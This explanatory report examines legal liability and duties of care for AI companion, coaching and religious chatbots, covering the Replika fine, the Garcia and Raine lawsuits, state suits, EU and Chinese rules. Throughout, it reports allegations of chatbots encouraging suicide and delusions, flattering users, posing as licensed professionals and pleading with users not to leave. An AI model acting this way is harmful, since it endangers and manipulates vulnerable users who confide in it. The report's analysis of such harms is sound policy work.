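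In June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend the block if Luka improved its privacy notice, asked for users' ages and made anyone it turned away wait before trying again with a different date of birth.

In April 2025 the authority issued its final decision and fined Luka €5 million. It found that in February 2023 Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for its use of data, had given users inadequate information and had no age checks. It also found flaws in the newer age checks. The maximum fine was at least €20 million.

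Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, treats age verification as the most immediate compliance test for companion apps. The missing legal basis matters at least as much to adults, who can pass any age check and still not know what happens to the things they confide. Luka could challenge the decision in an Italian court, but no ruling on an appeal appears to have been published. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model but does not seem to have announced a result.

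The authority fined Luka without deciding whether Replika makes people dependent, because it did not need to. Compensation for psychological injury is more a matter for product liability law. Data protection law was useful mainly because it let the authority restrict the app immediately, before spending 26 months establishing what Luka had done wrong.

Sudden restrictions can also hurt people who are attached to a companion. In the same month as the block, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, and many users grieved for companions that seemed to have changed overnight. It is unclear whether the Italian order prompted the change. An authority that suspends a companion app could reduce this harm by requiring advance notice when the danger allows it and by ensuring that users can download their conversations, which the GDPR already entitles them to request.

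## Lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns

A fine like Luka's goes to the state, so a family that wants compensation for a death has to sue. Since 2024, dozens of families and former users in the United States have filed lawsuits, nearly all against OpenAI or the company behind Character.AI. No jury appears to have decided any of these cases yet, so most accounts of how users were harmed are still allegations.

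### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, a family has to prove that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that the failure caused a harm the law compensates. Under strict product liability, the family has to prove that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury, regardless of how careful the company was.

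Suppose a suicidal man tells a coaching app about his plans and it keeps discussing his morning routine. His family would argue in a negligence claim that a careful company would have tested for this. In a strict liability claim, they would argue that a coaching app without a crisis protocol is defective, however much the company tested it.

A product can be defective because it lacks a warning or because of its design. California courts use two tests for defective design. Under one, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the family must show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

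### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleges that he began using Character.AI at 14 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, some of which had sexual conversations with him. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

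The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. In the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue. At that stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so her ruling did not determine why Sewell died.

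Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. US courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and have refused to do so for violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims arose from design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not where they arose from what the characters said. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes this as the approach courts had already taken to endless scrolling and notifications on social media.

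The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a social media feed. An age check is plainly part of the design, but a character's hesitant "uhm" is both a design choice and part of what it says. The same is true of a companion's lonely tone when the company wrote that instruction into the system prompt.

The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output is speech. The companies compared chatbots with video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, but did not explain why words assembled by a language model express anything.

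FIRE, a free speech group, calls this analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some merit, because users read the output as dialogue and fiction, and the First Amendment protects readers as well as writers. But Conway left the question open for later in the case. FIRE also points out that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

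In considering whether the companies owed Sewell a duty of care, Conway found that they did not have the kind of control over him that a hospital has over a patient. The lack of such control was also a reason for the decision in *Nally*. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it, and Garcia had alleged that the companies knew of the dangers before they released the app. The same reasoning could apply to a wellness or religious app whose maker had similar warnings.

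Conway also allowed the claims against Google to proceed. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model originated at Google and that Google supplied computing services tailored to it, which could make Google liable as the maker of a component. It would not have been enough that Character.AI used similar technology Google had made public. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that, at this early stage, the judge could not consider what Google had done to fix the problems its employees had raised. Companies that supply models to wellness apps could face similar claims.

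In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. The settlement came before any trial, so Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's view and does not bind other courts.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, the namesake of California's Adam's Law. They allege that his conversations with ChatGPT grew more personal until it became his "confidant and therapist", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to detect and stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not to end conversations about self-harm. Their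 *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 response, the company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he started using ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use. A jury could accept that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help and still find that its other replies made matters worse.

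In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought *Raine* together with 11 other cases so one judge could manage their evidence and common legal questions. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until a judge took charge of them. By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in Lebanon. Habib told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that ChatGPT had made Mathias believe a person of his character was bound to suffer.

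Three of the seven people or families who asked for the cases to be coordinated, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, sued over harm they suffered themselves rather than over a death. The petitioners blame ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability for making users psychologically dependent. In July 2026 a Californian with bipolar disorder sued separately, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

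The coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents some of the plaintiffs. This may help the plaintiffs' design claims, because Moore and colleagues found that the older GPT-4 Turbo endorsed delusions less often than GPT-4o. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that OpenAI already had a safer alternative.

The families may have more trouble showing that ChatGPT is a product. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them. If the San Francisco judge takes the same view of ChatGPT, the families will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

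People who never used the chatbot have a harder case, because the company would have had to foresee violence against someone else. One of the coordinated suits concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The bank acting for her estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The son's estate sued in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case until the state case ends (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

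In another federal case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

Causation may be the hardest point for most plaintiffs to prove. In California, the chatbot must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not have been the only cause. An existing illness does not defeat the claim, because a company can be liable for making a vulnerable person worse, but it does let the company argue that something else caused the harm. In Sewell's case, for example, a jury would have heard that he had a diagnosis and that his parents had taken away his phone a few days before he died.

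Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, for instance when the defendant had a special responsibility for the person or caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse to suicide.

Chat logs give both sides unusually detailed evidence. A jury can read what the user and the chatbot wrote, and when, and see whether the chatbot encouraged a suicidal thought or tried to discourage it. But the logs cannot show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

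Research on large groups is less useful in court, because the average effect can be tiny, as it was in the year-long Character.AI survey, even if one person is severely harmed.

### What the terms of service can prevent

OpenAI's terms say that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and the company cites those terms in its defence against the Raines. That defence is weak against children, who can usually cancel contracts they made as minors. Garcia cancelled any contract on her son's behalf. Courts also generally refuse to let a manufacturer use a consumer contract to avoid strict liability for physical injury. Clauses that make users responsible for their own safety, like those in the companion apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, may therefore give companies little protection.

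Arbitration clauses are more effective against adults than against minors. They send a dispute to a private arbitrator, with no jury and usually no published decision. But relatives who sue for their own loss after a death never agreed to the terms, and California courts often let them sue in court. An adult suing over her own breakdown cannot use that argument.

Since January 2026, California has also barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The right to sue under SB 243 took effect the same month, so it probably cannot help families whose relatives died earlier.

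### The suits by states

State governments can sue chatbot companies under consumer protection law. They usually need to show only that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, and they don't have to prove that a chatbot caused anyone's death.

| State | Defendant and date | Main legal theory | Remedy available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Character Technologies, January 2026 | Unfair and deceptive practices that endanger children, and misuse of their data | Court order and civil penalties |
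| Pennsylvania | Character Technologies, May 2026 | Unlicensed practice of medicine | Court order to stop |
| Florida | OpenAI, June 2026 | Deceptive safety claims and harm to users | Court order and civil penalties |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI, October 2026 | Deceptive safety claims, harm to users and collection of children's data | Court orders and civil penalties |

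None of these suits appears to have produced a final judgment. Pennsylvania's comes closest to enforcing the rules for clinicians. The state alleges that a Character.AI character claimed to be a psychiatrist with a Pennsylvania licence. The company says its characters are fictional and carry disclaimers. Garcia had made a similar complaint about therapist characters, but Conway noted that she never alleged her son believed they were licensed. A licensing authority does not need to show that anyone was deceived if the law forbids the claim itself.

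Private plaintiffs have also begun to use the licensing argument. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy who had died alleged that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning how she should reduce her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

The eight states filed separately on October 14 but coordinated their work, and long passages of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their main accusation is that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. The states emphasise OpenAI's promises to parents, but they also allege that it misled the general public by presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". As evidence they cite the age ratings of OpenAI's app, the company's origins as a non-profit and its unfulfilled promise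 to devote more computing power to safety research.

The evidence about age ratings is stronger than the evidence about corporate structure. A parent may well rely on an age rating when deciding whether to let a child use an app, but few people probably choose a chatbot because of how its maker is structured. The states also treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

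OpenAI says ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers and reminds people to take breaks. It also says teenage users average under 15 minutes a day on it and nearly nine in ten use it for learning, information or similar purposes (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are weak evidence about the small number of heavy users at the centre of the lawsuits.

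OpenAI's better argument may be that its product has changed. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate the teen version OpenAI introduced in August. That timing would help OpenAI more against an order about future conduct than against penalties for past conduct, but Common Sense Media has reported that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

The states have reason to expect a settlement. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child safety measures to Facebook and Instagram.

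### Why wellness and religious apps face few suits

Reported injury suits against dedicated wellness, coaching or religious apps are very hard to find. The closest case involving spiritual guidance is another suit against OpenAI. In July 2026 a Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT mixed dangerous medical advice with spiritual guidance, leading him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

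Small audiences explain much of the difference. There are 33 coordinated cases for ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. At that rate, Bible Chat's 5 million monthly users would bring about 0.2 of a case. But Character.AI has had about 20 million monthly users, and at least six families had sued its maker by late 2025, a much higher rate than for ChatGPT. Its romantic role-play and many teenage users probably explain some of the gap.

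The apps may also cause less harm, since a chatbot that reminds people to sleep gives them fewer reasons to become attached. The evidence for this is thin, because the main crisis tests covered companions and general-purpose assistants. A lack of lawsuits is also weak evidence of safety. In 2023, for example, a Belgian widow told a newspaper that a character on the companion app Chai had encouraged her husband to end his life, but no lawsuit seems to have followed.

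Arbitration clauses could hide some disputes, but dozens of plaintiffs have sued OpenAI in court even though its terms also include one. Money and publicity seem more important. Lawyers in these cases usually earn a share of what they win, so they have little reason to spend years suing a company that could not pay. Families may also be less likely to search a prayer app for an explanation than a chatbot they have seen in the news.

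### The new European liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so the main dispute in *Garcia* would not arise, and it covers medically recognised harm to psychological health. As under US strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

If a Dutch woman develops psychosis after months of using a companion app launched in January 2027, she must prove that the app was defective, that she had a recognised illness and that the defect caused it. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its safety tests and system prompts. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the app was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes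 proof excessively difficult and she has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

Its terms of service cannot exclude this liability. The developer of the underlying model may also be liable if the model was a defective component. The directive would not compensate someone who is lonelier or more dependent on a chatbot but has no medically recognised condition.

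An app company could revive the dispute over words and design by arguing that a dangerous reply is just information. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable under the earlier directive for printing harmful health advice. The comparison is weak because a chatbot generates its reply in response to what the user has said, while a newspaper prints the same column for every reader. Courts have not yet decided the point.

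Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software. A chatbot may come under the new rules once its maker changes it substantially, and replacing the underlying model could well count as such a change. Under the new rules, a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help an injured user win compensation.

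## Which duties of care the products should carry

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to another person. A court hearing a negligence claim compares a company's conduct with what a careful company would have done, but there is no settled view of what a careful maker of an AI life coach or an AI Jesus would do. Scholars and professional bodies have proposed several ways to decide which steps a chatbot's maker should take.

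### Duties that depend on the promise

*Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying a company's duties to the benefit it promises. The paper draws on interviews with 24 experts in health technology, policy, ethics and clinical care, and on more than 100 US policy documents. It compares AI tools with four existing products and services. An over-the-counter drug guarantees relief to people with a particular condition. A primary care provider guarantees effective treatment or a referral to someone who can give it. A nutritional supplement offers healthy people a general improvement and guarantees almost nothing. A yoga instructor guarantees equally little, but the quality of the teaching affects how much the student benefits.

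For tools that guarantee relief, the experts put safety, effectiveness and equal access first. For tools that resemble supplements or yoga classes, they worried more that people would use the tools in place of medical care or friends. On this view, an ineffective habit coach is a minor problem, but it becomes a serious one if a severely depressed man relies on it for a year instead of seeing a doctor.

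Tying a company's duties to its promises gives it an incentive to promise less, as device law does. Cooper and colleagues partly avoid this by setting some tests for every tool that people could use for well-being support, including how well it detects suicidal thoughts and refers people to care. They acknowledge that a single chatbot conversation can move from small talk to a disclosure of self-harm, but leave open how the duties should change when it does. A company's promises are a sensible guide to how much evidence it needs, but not to how its chatbot should respond to someone in danger.

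### A duty of loyalty

In a 2016 article, the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should be "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must act in the interest of the person who trusts them. Balkin reasoned that users, like patients, reveal a great deal to a company that knows far more about them than they know about it. The company would therefore owe them confidentiality, care and loyalty. The idea suits companion apps better than most online services, because people confide in them.

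Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users. They also argued that a company that depends on targeted advertising could not be loyal to its users without giving up its business model, and that the fiduciary label might distract lawmakers from stronger measures such as breaking up dominant companies. Balkin replies that directors have no duty to break the law for shareholders, so a statutory duty to users would prevail.

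That reply is convincing, but it doesn't resolve the financial conflict of interest, which depends on how the company charges. A company that charges a flat subscription can offer a loyal coach without losing much revenue. A company that charges a grieving widow by the minute earns more when she finds it hard to hang up. A specific limit on per-minute charges might protect her better than a general duty of loyalty.

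Loyalty also requires deciding what is in the user's interest. Knox and colleagues distinguish between what people want now and what they want for themselves, as with a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. A user may want her companion to agree with her tonight but also want to stop quarrelling with her sister. Courts can identify plain disloyalty, such as using her loneliness to sell her an upgrade, much more easily than they can decide which of those wishes a chatbot should serve.

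### What professional bodies expect

Human coaches are a closer comparison than doctors because, like most of these apps, they usually work without a licence. The International Coach Federation's *Code of Ethics* (2020) committed members to confidentiality, to explaining in advance when they would break it, such as when a client is in danger, and to respecting a client's right to stop at any time. The federation, the largest professional body for coaches, has since revised the code. Members who break it can lose their credentials, but it doesn't bind coaches who never join.

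The International Coaching Federation's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) sets basic and advanced requirements for software. At the basic level, a system must disclose before coaching starts that it is not human, state its limits, get the client's agreement to coaching without a human, and explain how to find a human coach. It should keep a neutral, professional tone. At the advanced level, it must repeat in every session that it is AI and let the client book a human coach.

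The standards are weakest on mental health. A basic system only has to warn that it is not meant for mental health and explain where to find help. Looking for signs of risk is an advanced requirement, and a system that finds them only has to explain its limits. A coach could therefore meet the basic standard while continuing to help a suicidal user plan their week. Developers can also certify themselves and choose which parts of the standard they claim to meet. At least four of the seven working group members had ties to AI coaching ventures, which gave the group expertise but also a commercial interest in light requirements.

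The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) sets stricter expectations and covers general-purpose assistants as well as wellness apps. The association wants independent audits before release, tested crisis procedures, protective privacy settings by default and limits on features that make chatbots seem human. It advises people to use these products alongside professional care, not in place of it. The advisory has no legal force, and psychologists have a professional interest in care being provided by humans. But a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

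### Honesty about identity and authority

A company can meet most of this duty by showing a clear notice at the start and having the chatbot answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks what it is. The chatbot must not claim a licence it does not have. The American Psychological Association wants lawmakers to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, and some states already restrict this.

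The maker of an AI Jesus can meet the duty of disclosure without anyone having to rule on theology. It can disclose that software writes the replies, which texts and tradition they draw on, and whether any church has approved the product. The coaching federation asks for similar information about a system's creators and theoretical basis.

The duty to tell users truthfully what they are talking to is the easiest for an outsider to check. A journalist or regulator can ask a chatbot whether it is human, licensed or divine in a hundred different ways, including in the middle of a role-play, and count the false answers. There is reasonably good evidence that people need this information, since users of religious chatbots often ask whom they are talking to. Constant reminders have less support and remain untested. An honest answer briefly interrupts the user's immersion, while repeated notices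 may also make the product less comforting to lonely users.

### Evidence behind the claims

Users cannot easily judge advice for themselves. Bertina and Shakeri cite research that treats algorithmic advice as a "credence good", whose quality buyers cannot observe directly and instead judge by signs such as fluent language and a confident tone. Language models write fluently and confidently whether the advice is good or bad.

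Cooper and colleagues propose that companies name their product's "active ingredient", the mechanism that is supposed to help, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or goal setting, and publish the evidence for it. This standard would require more than an unsupported slogan but less than a full clinical trial. None of their experts considered a tool responsible if its maker couldn't name such a mechanism. Several compared such tools to social media, whose makers learned only later that anger was part of what kept people engaged.

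Naming an ingredient takes little effort and gives outsiders something to check. But evidence that a therapy works when trained people deliver it does not show that a chatbot delivers it well. An AI coach and a written questionnaire had similar results, which suggests that the ingredient may also work without the chatbot. Some experts in Cooper and colleagues' study also considered the standard too lenient.

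A company that promises a measurable effect should test its own product. A trial with two equal groups needs about 280 people in total, before allowing for dropouts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of a fifth would require nearly 800. Large companies can afford trials of this size, but they are a serious expense for small companies, which can avoid them by claiming less. Claims that prayer brings someone closer to God need no trial, but a prayer app advertised as lowering anxiety should meet the same standard as a secular app that makes the same claim.

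### Crisis response and referral

Every product that holds open-ended conversations should have a duty to assess suicide risk and refer users at risk to help, however it is advertised. The clinicians whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed called suicide risk assessment and guaranteed referral "non-negotiable", and said that asking about suicidal thoughts was not enough. One recommended that software look for extreme statements in three to five interactions in a row, even if they are spread over a day. That would catch some people whose individual messages look harmless.

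Guaranteed referral is probably too much to ask of a small wellness app. A clinic can book an appointment and ring a patient who misses it, but an app may give someone a phone number and never know whether she calls. A reasonable minimum is for the chatbot to recognise explicit danger, stop any role-play, withhold methods of harm, offer a helpline that works in the user's country and keep talking supportively. Contacting other people is a separate step, and is easier to justify if the user chose the contact in advance.

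Outsiders can use simulated users, as Liao and colleagues did, to check whether a product meets the minimum, provided they score both the chatbot's replies and whether it noticed the danger. Products differed widely in those tests, which is good evidence that companies can do better, although no trial has shown how many deaths a better protocol prevents. The main drawback is false alarms, so the automatic response should do little harm to someone who was never in danger.

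### Using attachment against the user

A company should have a duty not to use its users' attachment against them. Its characters should not beg users to stay, and it should not time offers for when users are lonely or make affection depend on payment. It should leave unprompted messages off until the user turns them on. It should not have to prevent attachment, since many people are paying for comfort.

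Shi and colleagues want regulators to go further and make companies separate emotional support from engagement measures such as time spent and return visits. This addresses the cause, because a model that developers reward for long sessions may learn to plead with users to stay, even if nobody asked it to. But the proposal is hard to enforce. Although anyone can record what a chatbot says when a user says goodbye, only an inspector with access to internal documents can find out what the developer rewarded during training.

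Shi and colleagues would also cap how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, and the American Psychological Association recommends limits on memory. The evidence for such limits is thin, because the main trials did not vary how much the chatbot remembered. A cap could also make a coach less helpful and force a bereaved user to explain every evening that her husband has died. Letting people see and edit what the chatbot remembers, and switch its memory off, would burden them less, although the most attached users may never use these controls.

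Experiments provide good evidence that manipulative farewells keep people talking, but the evidence that any design feature causes lasting dependence is much weaker. The evidence therefore supports a ban on specific tactics more strongly than a general duty to keep users independent. A ban would cost companies some revenue, but Flourish already does without such tactics.

### China's duty to watch for dependence

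China has gone further than the United States or the European Union by requiring companies to watch for dependence in adults. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published Order No. 21 on April 10, 2026, and it took effect on July 15. The law firm Latham & Watkins translates its title as the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services.

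The regulators narrowed the measures before adopting them. The December 2025 draft covered AI that simulates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned of that draft that much depended on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text requires "sustained" emotional interaction and excludes customer service, work assistants, education and similar tools unless they involve such interaction. A general-purpose assistant that someone confides in every night could still be either covered or excluded.

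| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 8 and 10 | Avoid flattery that induces dependence and damages real relationships, and not make dependence a goal of the service |
| 12 and 13 | Ask users for an emergency contact or guardian, and alert that person if the user is clearly in extreme danger |
| 16 | Let users copy and delete their chats, and get separate consent before training models on sensitive ones |
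| 18 | Show a prominent notice that the content is AI-generated when a user seems dependent, and a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use |
| 19 | Stop promptly when the user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation |
| 20 | Announce in advance that the service will close, if possible |
| 22 and 23 | Assess safety at launch, after major changes and at 100,000 monthly users or one million registered ones |

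Article 19 comes close to directly banning the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested. It is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can type "goodbye" and read the reply.

The duty to notice dependence is much vaguer. The measures do not define "excessive dependence", and current software has trouble detecting the signs that would worry a clinician most, such as a user returning compulsively. A false alarm does little harm because the user sees only a notice, but most users learn nothing new from it. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), the Chinese academic Liu Xiaochun says reminders are appropriate when users begin to confuse virtual bonds with real relationships. Such confusion would be a better trigger than heavy use alone, but harder for software to recognise.

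The fines are small. Where other laws set no penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. The power to suspend a service matters far more. Provincial regulators must also review safety assessments every year, and app stores must check them before listing an app, so a small developer cannot easily ignore the rules.

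Xinhua reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest AI services, had announced that they were suspending their AI agent features shortly before the rules took effect. It did not give their reasons. If the rules were the cause, some companies found it easier to remove features than to supervise them. But Chen Liang, who heads an AI law school in Chongqing, told the Economic Information Daily that the measures would push companies away from maximising immersion and towards healthier products. The rules have been in force for less than five months, and no published study appears to show whether users have become less dependent.

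### Confidentiality

A company that invites people to confide in it should keep chats out of advertising, ask before training models on them, let users delete them, and explain who can read them. The coaching federation's advanced standard requires a public list of where client data are stored and everyone who may have access to them. The company should also tell users that it cannot promise complete secrecy, because a court can order it to hand over records.

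Outsiders can check part of an app's duty of confidentiality by recording which other companies the app contacts while someone uses it. They cannot see what happens on the company's own servers, so a regulator or auditor needs access to those. BetterHelp disclosed user data to advertisers, and people who fear such exposure may conceal suicidal thoughts. Companies lose advertising revenue and training data under this duty, which matters most to free services.

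Confidentiality also conflicts with safety checks. The American Psychological Association recommends both regular human review of a representative sample of conversations and strong privacy protections. A company can do both if its reviewers mainly use simulated chats and real conversations from people who have agreed to share them. These volunteers will not be typical users, so the company will still miss some failures.

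### Leaving and being left

Cancelling should take no longer than subscribing, and a request to cancel should not go through the AI character. A tester can time both processes in an afternoon. There is strong evidence that companies obstruct people who try to cancel, as the Genesis Tech case suggests. A company that makes cancelling easy loses only the customers who no longer want to pay.

Much less law covers what happens when a company withdraws or changes a product its users rely on. A company can close an app overnight, or replace the model and change a familiar character's personality. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, protests from attached users led it to restore the older model for subscribers within days. Knox and colleagues list vulnerability to a product's closure among the harmful traits of AI companions. China's measures require companies to give notice,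 where possible, before closing a service, but they don't mention changes of personality.

A reasonable rule would require companies to give users 30 days' notice before withdrawing a persona or knowingly changing its character, and to let them download their conversations. The 30-day period is a judgement, since nobody seems to have tested how much notice helps. The rule would need an exception for urgent safety fixes, because a model that encourages delusions should not stay online for another month. Companies would also have to pay to keep old models running for longer.

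When a company closes a companion app, its notice to users can be kind as well as informative. Knox and colleagues describe Tamagotchi, the digital pets of the 1990s. Some died of neglect, which upset the children who looked after them, while others found a partner and moved away. The company could write a farewell like the second ending, provided it also told users plainly that it was ending the service.

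### Testing before release and reporting of incidents

A company should test its product with simulated vulnerable users before release and again after each major change. Even if a chatbot handles 300 independent crisis conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a service with 30 suicidal users a week would fail one of them about every three weeks. Companies therefore also need to record what happens after release.

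The American Psychological Association wants independent auditors to check products for safety, effectiveness, bias and data security before release. Shi and colleagues propose that major platforms publish audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness or less human contact. The public would learn more from either kind of audit than from the coaching federation's self-certification. Full audits could be too expensive for small developers, but a regulator could test every popular app on one shared set of simulated crises, like the one Liao and colleagues used. The regulator would have to change the questions often so that companies couldn't train their models on them.

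Organisations that buy coaching for their staff can also do some checking. The International Coaching Federation publishes questions for them to ask suppliers about subjects such as limits, bias and data access. Individuals who download an app don't have an organisation's bargaining power.

Makers of medical devices must report serious injuries, but makers of wellness apps mostly have no such duty. A similar rule could require these companies to report deaths, hospital admissions and serious failures of a crisis protocol that they learn of. Companies will resist, because each report could become evidence in a lawsuit. A partial answer is to borrow from aviation in the United States, where pilots can report safety problems confidentially, with some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. If companies receive similar protection, injured users should still be able to sue.

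### Objections

One objection is that adults should be free to choose a flattering friend, just as they are free to choose a bad diet. Most of the experts in Cooper and colleagues' study thought adults should be responsible for how they use supplement-like tools if makers fully disclose the benefits and risks. One participant doubted that disclosure changes much, because people eat biscuits with the nutrition label in front of them.

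Requirements for honesty, evidence, confidentiality and easy exit mostly increase adults' freedom, because they help people choose and change their minds. Limits on memory or warmth are more paternalistic and need better evidence than researchers have produced so far. A rule against pleas to stay protects a choice, because it restricts what the company does after someone has decided to leave. The rule could reasonably exempt an adult who deliberately writes a jealous character for a role-play.

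Religious freedom is a strong objection to any duty that depends on doctrine, but not to requiring a working cancel button or a helpline. A duty not to foster dependence is harder to apply, because a religion may ask for daily prayer and deference to authority. Regulators should look for pressure to pay or to cut off other people, and disregard how often someone prays. The Chinese measures show why this limit matters, because the article that bans inducing dependence also bans content that promotes "illegal religious activities" or contradicts socialist values.

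Surveillance is the most serious drawback of monitoring users for dependence. A company cannot notice that a user is withdrawing from her friends without analysing her private conversations over months, and the resulting record would interest advertisers, insurers and the police. China's requirement to ask for an emergency contact also makes confiding in a chatbot less private. Someone whose violent husband is the obvious contact may decide to say nothing. It would be safer to limit routine monitoring to immediate danger, keep the results only briefly and bar their use for anything else. Companies could study dependence through surveys of users who agree to take part.

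Strict duties could also remove cheap support from people with no alternative. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that some young people may have no other private outlet, for instance because their home is unsafe. Strict duties could also drive out cautious products while their competitors carry on, as happened with Woebot, an early therapy chatbot with largely scripted replies. According to Cooper and colleagues, Woebot closed while seeking FDA authorisation, partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate it and partly because rivals using language models never sought authorisation.

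Some of the experts thought large benefits could justify severe harm to a few users. A psychiatric nurse practitioner compared such tools with lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder that by her account causes a serious and potentially fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Others, mostly from ethics and design, found this trade-off unacceptable for chatbots. The comparison is also weak because chemists cannot easily remove lamotrigine's side effect, and clinicians warn patients about it, whereas a company can often fix a dangerous reply at modest cost. Companies should therefore take reasonable precautions, even if benefits to many people may excuse the harms that remain.

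### A $10-a-month coaching app

Suppose a company sells an AI coach for $10 a month. The coach remembers users' goals, and the company promises only that it will help them "build better habits". The company is considering adding Maya, a character who is always pleased to hear from the user, and advertising that the app "reduces anxiety". The table shows which duties of care each change would add.

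| Duty | Habit coach with memory | Added by the Maya persona | Added by the anxiety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
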